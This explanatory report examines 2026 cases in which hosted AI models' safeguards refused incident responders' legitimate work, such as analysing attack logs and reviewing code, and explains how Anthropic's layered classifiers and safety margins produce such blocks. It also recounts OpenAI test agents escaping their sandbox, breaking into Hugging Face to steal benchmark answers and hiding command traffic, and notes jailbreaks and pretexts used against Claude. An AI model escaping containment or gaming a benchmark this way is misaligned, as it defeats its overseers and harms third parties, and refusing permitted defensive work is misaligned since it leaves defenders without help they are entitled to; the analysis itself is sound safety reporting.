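# Security incidents in which frontier AI models refused to help the defenders, and what they show about safeguard design

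## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the refused log analysis

Security teams now use large language models for much of their reading, including logs, suspicious scripts and the traces intruders leave behind. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's servers. Customers reach them over the internet, usually through a programming interface (an API), and the developer can filter, log and refuse whatever customers send. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters don't apply.

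Developers of hosted models reasonably worry that some customers will use the models to break into computers, so they add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They train the model to decline certain requests, set rules about who gets access, and run classifiers, which are separate automatic filters that score requests or answers and can block them. But a defender who wants to understand an attack has to work with the attacker's commands and code, so a safeguard that blocks attack material will sometimes block the defender too. Several security teams have reported this problem, and their cases can inform how developers keep a capable model away from attackers while leaving it available to defenders.

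The case that brought the problem to wide notice is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The intrusion

Hugging Face runs a public platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. The first account of the break-in was the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Its longer, more technical *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, counts about 17,600 recovered attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters. According to extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the first recovered action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The attacker spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems and the rest getting into them.

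The attackers turned out to be AI agents (language models that run in a loop and operate software tools) that OpenAI was testing. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the intrusion during an internal run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had run them without the classifiers that guard its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied the environment with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions, which were likely to be there.

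Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a code-running service open to anyone on the internet. The agents used it as a base to attack the Hugging Face servers that process datasets uploaded by users. Two weaknesses let them in. A dataset file could point to a file on the server's own disk instead of to data, and the server would return that file's contents, including secrets and access tokens. The agents could also hide a short program in a dataset's configuration, and the server would run it.

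The agents used stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that they had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. But according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they read was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

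The daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, show that the work was spread unevenly across days.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment, building a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
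| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, use of stolen credentials, source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping a foothold, cleaning up |

Attackers direct compromised machines through a channel called command and control, or C2. The agents built theirs out of ordinary public websites, including text-sharing pages and a service that records web requests, so the traffic looked unremarkable. They also cut their payloads (the code an attacker runs on a victim's system) into chunks, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. As a result, Hugging Face's logs were full of text that nobody could read at a glance.

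Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the defenders had to find the few that worked. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, but noze notes that the alert was not rated severe enough while the attack was running. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor of Redwood Research, describes many OpenAI agents coordinating the multi-day hack on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Hugging Face's less complete account described the attacker as a single autonomous agent.

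When Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems on 19 July. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in their investigation, learned that it already had, and realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's responders therefore did their first round of analysis without knowing who had attacked them and without help from OpenAI, the one company that could have told them.

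### The refused requests

The incident responders at Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. While shutting down the intrusion, they retrieved part of the agents' own logs from the outside service the agents had used as a base, and they could match those entries against Hugging Face's platform records.

The defenders needed to use the log to reconstruct the order of events and find the indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file names and other marks that help defenders recognise the same intruder elsewhere. They also had to separate real damage from decoys and work out which credentials the agents had touched. This last task was perhaps the most urgent, because a company needs to know which keys an intruder has copied to know which ones to cancel.

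The log was too large to analyze by hand, so Hugging Face set up its own agents, which used a language model to work through all of it. It first turned to what it called frontier models behind commercial APIs, meaning the strongest hosted models on the market.

The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, exploit payloads and records from the attacker's command-and-control (C2) channel, and asking the models to explain or decode them. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. An attacker who wanted help fixing the code could have sent nearly the same text, and the text is most of the information a filter has.

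Hugging Face blamed safeguards that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders saw for themselves that the requests failed, but their explanation was a diagnosis by a customer who could not see the system that produced the refusals. The diagnosis is plausible, since exploit code pasted anonymously carries little sign of who sent it, but it does not show that no safeguard could distinguish defenders from attackers. A provider that knew the account belonged to a well-known company's security team would have had more evidence than the text alone. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme of looser access for vetted defenders, long after the agents had gone.

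The disclosure also omits the wording of the requests, how many Hugging Face sent, and how many failed. It does not describe any attempt to rephrase them, split the log into blander pieces, or ask a provider for an exception. According to the later timeline, as quoted by Forlini, the models "refused a large part of that work". This is a weaker claim than the 16 July statement that the attempt did not work, so some requests presumably got through. That may not have helped an automated pipeline much, because responders cannot use a reconstruction with large gaps to confirm that a given credential is safe.

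Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post drafted with Anthropic's Claude, offers another hint about the form of the refusals, because it mentions a screenshot of an API error in the timeline. An API error would suggest that a separate filter stopped the request, while a written answer declining to help would suggest that the model was trained to refuse. This is thin evidence from a secondary source, and it would cover only the request in the screenshot.

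### The switch to GLM-5.2

The responders moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June, and Business Insider had ranked it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model was about a month old, so an organisation with the same problem in the spring could not have used it.

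The team used a quantised version of the model, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision and so needs less memory. According to noze, the chip company Nvidia had published this version. The responders used it to decode most of the scrambled payloads, catalogue the exposed credentials and reconstruct the sequence of events.

Hugging Face reported two benefits of running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. First, the analysis could go ahead because no outside provider's filter could block the responders' requests. Open-weight models can still be trained to refuse requests, but the company mentioned no such refusals. Second, no attacker data and none of the credentials referenced in the log left the company's environment. Sending the log to a hosted model would have put a copy of live credentials on another company's servers during the break-in.

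That statement holds only for the analysis on GLM-5.2. According to the disclosure, the responders had tried the hosted models first. A provider can block a request only after receiving it, so they had already sent out at least some attack material. Hugging Face did not specify whether it included credentials. The team seems to have recognised the secrecy benefit after the switch, since it would hardly have started with commercial APIs if secrecy had been its overriding concern.

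### Which models refused

Hugging Face's first disclosure did not name the "providers" whose models had refused. On 22 July, Willison guessed that they were Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that this was a guess.

The timeline of 27 July identified the models the team had turned to first as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both from Anthropic. According to noze's paraphrase, Hugging Face complained that the models' safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit (taking it apart to see how it works) the same as launching one.

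It is unclear whether models from more than one company refused, though some retellings treat this as settled. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, but the published accounts name only two models, both from Anthropic. The plural may have been loose wording, or another company's models may also have refused and Hugging Face chose not to name them. No published account names OpenAI's public models among those that refused to help clean up after OpenAI's test models.

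Fable is the less surprising of the two. Anthropic sells one model under two names. When it released the current versions, it explained in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology so that the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations with an approved purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. A security team that uses Fable to analyse exploits is therefore using the version that Anthropic has restricted on that subject.

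Anthropic does not appear to have answered Hugging Face's account in public. A month before the intrusion, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) defended Fable's safeguards. The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because somebody had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the safeguards were strong, and cited as evidence many users' complaints that they were "overly broad". It added that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. So Anthropic knew before July that it was turning away some people with harmless purposes, and it was under pressure from a government that thought the safeguards too weak.

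In September, Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that the same abilities can benefit defenders. That acknowledgment is the closest Anthropic has come to addressing the kind of use that Hugging Face made of GLM-5.2, and it concerns a different version of the model.

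### What GLM-5.2 contributed to the response

Much of the press made GLM-5.2's role sound more heroic than it was. Shen (2026) is headlined *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. The web page for Udinmwen (2026), *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, has a title in which GLM-5.2 "stops" the rogue OpenAI model. These headlines give the impression that two AI systems fought over a network in real time and the Chinese one won.

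People at Hugging Face, acting on an alert from a monitoring system, stopped the intrusion before GLM-5.2 analysed the full log. That log runs up to the final action on 13 July, which noze places after the security team had cut network access. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) correctly reports that the team contained the intrusion and then used the model for the forensic review.

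Hugging Face used language models both to sort the security signals that exposed the attack and to read the logs later, but it reported refusals only for the log analysis, where it named GLM-5.2 as the replacement. OpenAI wrote that when its staff first got in touch, Hugging Face had stopped the activity and had begun containment and forensic reconstruction with its own open models. The refusals, then, did not let the agents in or keep them there, but they obstructed the work of finding out what the agents had taken. That work mattered for containment, because an intruder who has lost the connection can get back in with any stolen key that still works.

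The refusals seem almost certain to have caused some delay, since the responders had to try one route, watch it fail and build another, but Hugging Face did not say how long this took in its disclosure. It did say that AI analysis let it do in hours what usually takes days. That claim compares analysis using a language model with analysis by hand, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that had cooperated, and it leaves out the time spent on the failed attempts and on setting up a replacement. A team can lose half a day to refusals and still finish well ahead of people reading logs by eye. Hugging Face was also far better placed than most companies to switch quickly, because serving open models is its business and it had both the hardware and the staff to run one.

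### Hugging Face's advice and its interest in open models

Hugging Face concluded that, before an incident, defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run on their own infrastructure, to reduce the risk of a lockout and avoid exposing data. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

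Retellings often omit that sentence, though it changes which position one can fairly attribute to the company. Hugging Face did complain of an asymmetry, since no usage policy restricted its attacker while one hindered its own forensic work. At the time, it thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. In fact, OpenAI had itself relaxed the safeguards for a test. But Hugging Face recommended that defenders prepare, and did not ask providers to remove their safeguards.

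The company also has a stake in the advice. Its business depends on people downloading, sharing and running open models, so it benefits from a story in which hosted models fail in an emergency and an open one works. Four days after the disclosure, its site carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting an open model for cyber defence, which presented the incident as a lesson for every enterprise security team to act on at once. A Chinese report, *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026), adds that Hugging Face had been offering free computing for GLM-5.2 worldwide at its own expense. When OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, its announcement included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that the incident proved the company's long-held case for openness and for broad access to AI for every defender.

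None of this makes the refusals doubtful. Hugging Face named the models eleven days after it first complained, in a document that any of the companies involved could check against its own records, and Anthropic had already acknowledged that users found Fable's safeguards too broad. The commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the general advice. One success at Hugging Face does not show whether an ordinary company, without Hugging Face's machines and staff, should keep a model of this size ready for a break-in that may never come.

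## Other defenders who were refused, and what they used instead

Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, a second company under attack found that AI models stopped helping partway through its investigation, and it used a different workaround from Hugging Face's. The other reported cases come from planned work, such as code reviews and trials of new models, with no attack under way.

### OpenCode under attack

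OpenCode is an open-source AI coding agent. Its developer, Anomaly, also runs Console, a service that stores a team's API keys (the credentials that let software use a paid model) so that members can share access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the night of 16 October 2026, attackers got into an old Console system that Anomaly was shutting down. Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and that Anomaly warned them outsiders might have their keys.

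The known details of the refusals come from X posts by Dax Raad, a co-founder of Anomaly, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Raad said that attackers tried to break into OpenCode's systems nonstop for 48 hours and that the team ran defensive AI agents around the clock. The models helped with the analysis for a while, but began to refuse when the malicious code the team wanted them to examine set off safety filters. Raad called this "a bit frustrating".

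OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's Daybreak security project. OpenAI had added the Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The Blue tier is a form of verified access. It offers models that are less likely to refuse defensive work to users whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked. Raad said the access improved the team's ability to investigate.

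The evidence for the breach is good, since OpenCode confirmed it and Anthropic and Google both blocked the keys they believed the attackers had. The only evidence for the refusals is Raad's word. Bot Mutiny's account omits the models' names, the number of refusals, and the length of the wait for Daybreak Blue. Raad is not a neutral witness, because OpenCode competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, but he gave the episode little emphasis and said OpenAI's programme had helped.

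David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that OpenCode and Hugging Face had "hit the same wall mid-attack" and that the guardrails had backfired. "Mid-attack" fits OpenCode better than Hugging Face, which had already cut off the intruders by the time it analysed the full log. Nothing in Raad's account suggests that the refusals helped anyone steal the keys.

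OpenCode may also have been unusually well placed to get verified access quickly, because the attackers were running up bills on the accounts of OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI was already working with OpenCode to restore access and refund them. A company with no such connection to a model developer might wait longer.

### Refusals in planned work

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) describes a refusal during an ordinary security review. His team had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office tasks such as writing documents and sending messages. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Fable 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, to check its code.

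Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request for a security scan, and Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. Codex got further. It followed well-known procedures, like those published by MITRE, a US-funded non-profit, to map the ways an attacker might get in, and then refused to continue. Ng called the mapping decent but doesn't say what the next step would have been. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, ran them inside OpenWorker itself, and finished the review.

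Ng calls both events refusals, but the one with Fable 5 was milder. Claude Code offered a model fallback, which would have rerouted the flagged request to a less capable model. The team could apparently have continued with a weaker Claude model but chose not to. Ng doesn't list any flaws that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found, or compare their results with what the weaker Claude model would have found. So the case shows that the open-weight models didn't refuse the work, but not how well they did it.

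Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help a team find vulnerabilities in its own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so someone who wanted to attack its users could also have pasted it in and claimed to have written it.

Ng also campaigns on this subject. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an earlier letter about Hugging Face, he wrote that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims at stoking fear to win favourable regulation. He welcomed the incident as a clear example of open models helping defence, though he accepted refusals for some requests, such as help with clearly criminal acts. His letter about OpenWorker also promotes his own product. Still, this is probably the easiest case to check, because the code is public and the letter includes a one-line example of the kind of request that was refused.

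Similar complaints had begun as soon as Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried it on routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system automatically moved this work to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Of all the tasks in these cases, Lee's were the most similar to what Hugging Face needed a month later.

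CSO Online inferred that the filters might be reacting to cybersecurity as a subject instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones, though it said broader testing would have to confirm this. Anthropic had said that its safeguards were deliberately conservative and would block some harmless requests, and that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both the inference and the 5% figure could be true, since a small share of all sessions might include most of a security specialist's daily work.

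Two more complaints appear in InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of another TechCrunch article. Valentina Palmiotti of X-Force, IBM's security research group, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said that it refused ordinary code review, and that just asking it to write secure code got a user moved to Opus 4.8. Suiche, who was outside Anthropic, guessed that the filters were reacting to keywords.

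These were first impressions from the model's first day or so, and Palmiotti's "any request" was surely an exaggeration. Suiche also defended Anthropic's approach, saying it is better for a company releasing a model like this to start with very strict limits and loosen them over time than to let attackers' requests through by accident. Palmiotti was not speaking for all of IBM, either. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, an article about the company's security podcast, reports that experts see both promise and limits in safeguards.

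The June complaints also concern an earlier version of the safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak behind the US government's restrictions in over 99% of cases. Hugging Face and Ng's team had trouble after that change, so it evidently did not solve the problem, but the cases are too few to show whether it made the problem worse.

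Vulnerability researchers have a harder case to make, because part of their job is to write working attacks. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained why they need to in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and it is almost impossible to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce it. Researchers also use the attack to check that a fix works. A model that helps find suspected flaws but won't help trigger them therefore leaves the researcher with a long list of unconfirmed flaws. But a request for a working attack is also clearly dual-use, because the answer serves both defence and attack.

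According to the same article, people in the industry complained that models behaved inconsistently even for users whom a developer had verified. The same request could get a full answer, a trimmed one or a refusal at different times. OpenCode's solution may therefore be less dependable than Raad's brief account suggests.

InternetUA writes that some teams turn to open-weight models on their own machines after repeated refusals, but its named examples don't support this very well. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed software flaws, said his colleagues used hosted models mostly for reverse-engineering and did their vulnerability hunting and exploit writing on local systems. He said they did this for secrecy. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists.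 Crowdfense might well work this way even if hosted models never refused anything.

Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, argued that the developers' policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models, particularly the GLM family, which they can use without a supplier's approval. The article doesn't say that RemoteThreat or NCC Group had moved any of their own work to these models. The cases of Hugging Face and Ng's team are better evidence that people switch because of refusals.

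Irei (2026), in *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？*, reports that security vendors are also making their products less dependent on any single model, so that one provider's safeguards can't halt a customer's investigation. Greg Clark, chief executive of the threat-detection company ExtraHop, told Irei that attackers use whatever model suits them and switch when a better one appears, and that defenders need the same freedom. He did not describe a refusal at ExtraHop.

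### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of work | When the trouble came | What the user turned to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Live incident: attack logs | Early, when log analysis began | Substitute model: GLM-5.2 | The company's own reports |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | Live incident: malicious code | Partway | Verified access: Daybreak Blue | A co-founder's posts, secondhand |
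| OpenWorker with Codex | Planned security review | Partway, after mapping possible attacks | Substitute models: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Ng's first-hand letter |
| OpenWorker with Fable 5 | Planned security review | Early, at the request for a scan | The same substitute models, instead of the model fallback | Ng's first-hand letter |
| Lee, June 2026 | Trial of routine response and forensic tasks | Point in the task not given | None reported; the system rerouted the work to Opus 4.8 | Statement to CSO Online |
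| Palmiotti and Suiche, June 2026 | Reading, code review, secure coding | Early, by their description | None reported; Suiche described rerouting to Opus 4.8 | Public comments, secondhand |
| Crowdfense, July 2026 | Planned vulnerability research | No refusal reported | Local systems, for secrecy | Executive's statement, secondhand |

A substitute model here means another model that the user turns to after a refusal, as opposed to one that the developer swaps in.

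Refusals partway through a job are harder to plan for than early ones, which let a team choose another model before building anything around the first. OpenCode's models and Codex both did useful work before they stopped. OpenCode's models stopped at the malicious code itself, which a team might not have when it chooses a model. A security team that tests a hosted model on a few mild samples could reasonably conclude that it will cooperate, and learn during a break-in that it won't. The team would then have to hand a half-finished analysis to a different model.

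Delay also does much less harm when the work is planned. Ng's team could put off its review for a week, or apply for verified access and wait. Hugging Face and OpenCode had to find an alternative while they were still working out what the intruders had done. Both found one, but they had advantages that most companies lack.

None of these users reported the third option, going back to doing the work by hand, though it may well be the most common. *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, and that most security teams can't realistically build and run their own frontier-class model. It offers no case of its own as evidence. But a team that gives up on the model and reads the logs by eye has little to announce, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this rarely happens.

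The same problem affects the whole collection. People post about a refusal when it annoys them, and the people in these cases had an audience or a journalist to talk to. A responder who gives a hosted model a pile of logs and gets a good answer usually keeps working and doesn't post about it. Even in OpenCode's case, Bot Mutiny's account spends only half a sentence on the period when the models helped. Some refusals must also go unreported, since companies seldom like to discuss their breaches, and Ng mentions hearing from a number of frustrated security officers without naming any. The cases show that hosted models sometimes stop defenders from doing legitimate work, but not how often this happens.

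They also leave out the attackers whom safeguards rightly refused, since those attackers have no reason to complain in public. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the IT services company WWT, argues that blanket refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. Attackers and model developers hold most of the evidence, so it is hard to know how much these refusals stop.

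One attacker's records became public by luck. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how an intruder used a compromised server as a base for further attacks, and the server's owner downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, Claude did most of the scouting, break-ins and credential theft for the attacker, who kept presenting the work as an authorised security test. Codex refused some of the attacker's direct requests, including ones about live targets and exposed API keys. Those refusals would probably never have become public if the owner had wiped the server first.

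## How a hosted model comes to block a request

Suppose an incident responder copies forty lines of an attack log into a hosted model and asks it to decode a scrambled payload in one of them and explain what the payload did. The developer can act to stop that request at several stages, from training the model to taking action against the customer's account. Anthropic's system is the best example because the company has described its layers of safeguards in unusual detail, and Hugging Face named Anthropic's models as the ones that refused.

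### What training leaves out and what it teaches

A developer can leave a dangerous skill out of training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and wrote in its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

This worked only in part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Opus 5, describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With the safeguards off, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. But Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and the UK government's AI Security Institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Anthropic attributes this to models getting better at cyber tasks as they get better at everything else.

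The responder sees no sign of this layer because the model still answers, perhaps a little less well. The loss is probably small for someone who wants to read an exploit rather than write one. The main effect is indirect, through the filters. Anthropic gave Opus 5 looser filters because the model is worse at building attacks, and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

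Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. These refusals are in ordinary prose, often with a reason, and the responder can reply, add context or rephrase the request.

Anthropic measured how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, using single prompts across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Over the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. The company ran the test without the real-time filters it uses in production, so the figures reflect the models' own training. They suggest that the separate filters cause most of the false positives Fable 5's users complain about, and that trained refusals cause very few. But the models might refuse more often when given logs full of live attack code, which the test did not include.

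### The classifiers

Anthropic's cyber filter works in two stages, according to the same system card. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it.

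The classifiers check the model's answers as well as the user's requests. This may matter for the scrambled payload, which is unreadable in the request but would appear as decoded attack code in a correct answer. A request that got past the input filter could therefore still be blocked once the model began to answer.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works as an agent, because those could enable large-scale abuse. Hugging Face's log analysis was also a long agent task full of attack material. This plausibly made its traffic look more suspicious than one question about one command, though that is unproven.

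After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, command and control, evading defences, moving stolen data out | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
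| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering, debugging | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The responder's request involves log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering, which are all benign on this list. Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to refuse it. But the forty lines may also contain malware, command-and-control traffic and traces of stolen data leaving the network, all subjects in the top row. The categories describe what a person is doing, which the classifier has to infer from the text.

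### What the user sees after a block

In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the system notifies the user of the block and sends the request to a less capable model. Several security professionals encountered this model fallback in June.

On Anthropic's API, which Hugging Face used, automatic switching is off unless the customer configures it. Without it, the customer's software receives a short structured message. In Anthropic's example for developers, the message has no answer but includes a stop reason of "refusal", the category "cyber", and a sentence saying that the request could enable cyber harm.

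Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers, says that a classifier refusal is returned as a successful response, not an error. A hastily built pipeline that checks only for errors could therefore log an empty result and move on to the next entry. The one published clue about the form of Hugging Face's refusals is a screenshot that reportedly showed an API error. The distinction makes that clue weaker, though a customer's software may well display Anthropic's refusals as errors.

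In June 2026 Anthropic had to change a safeguard that gave users no notice. According to company statements reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on how well it would help people develop frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within days it announced that it would tell users whenever it moved such a flagged request to Opus 4.8, as it already did in cybersecurity and biology, and would give API users a reason for any refusal. An 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 mentions the earlier version of these limits.

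The hidden limits therefore did not cover security work, but responders still had good reason to care about their use. A team that is refused knows it has a gap to fill, but it may believe it has found everything if it is given a deliberately weakened analysis instead.

The last layer applies to the user's account. Anthropic analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse, which users don't see while they work. The rules are most explicit for security professionals whom Anthropic has verified and exempted from some blocks. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company by default requires them to accept data retention and human review of automated safety flags, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. Human review probably protects responders, because uploading attack logs for a day would trigger many alarming flags that a person could quickly explain.

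### The safety margin

A classifier that blocked only the requests it judged clearly harmful would miss many harmful ones, because its judgments are uncertain and users try to fool it. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold for blocking much lower, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks make up the safety margin.

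The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, most of which are narrow and shift the boundary only a little. If the classifier normally blocks a wide band of harmless requests, a user who gets slightly past it gains access only to some of those. An attacker would need a much stronger jailbreak to reach the material Anthropic wants to protect. This is a good reason to have some margin, but it gives little guidance on how wide the margin should be.

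Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Without safeguards, every Fable customer would have had those abilities. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. It expected the wide margin to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

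Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. It later estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that perfecting the filters first would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The same announcement describes how Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules about what to allow and what to block, to spell out harmless uses. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, two months after launch. So much of the original biology margin came from an unfinished classifier rather than from harmless requests that nobody could tell apart from dangerous ones. The same may be true of cybersecurity, though the biology result doesn't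 establish it.

Anthropic describes blocks on benign work as probable "false positives as part of the safety margin". This wording can be confusing because it makes the blocks both errors and a foreseen result of Anthropic's policy. A responder who receives a refusal can't tell whether the classifier assessed the log wrongly or assessed it fairly accurately and blocked it for being too close to prohibited use.

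### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. People immediately noticed the wide margins on Fable 5's filters. A writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and the system sent the request to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). The writer judged the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model.

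Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

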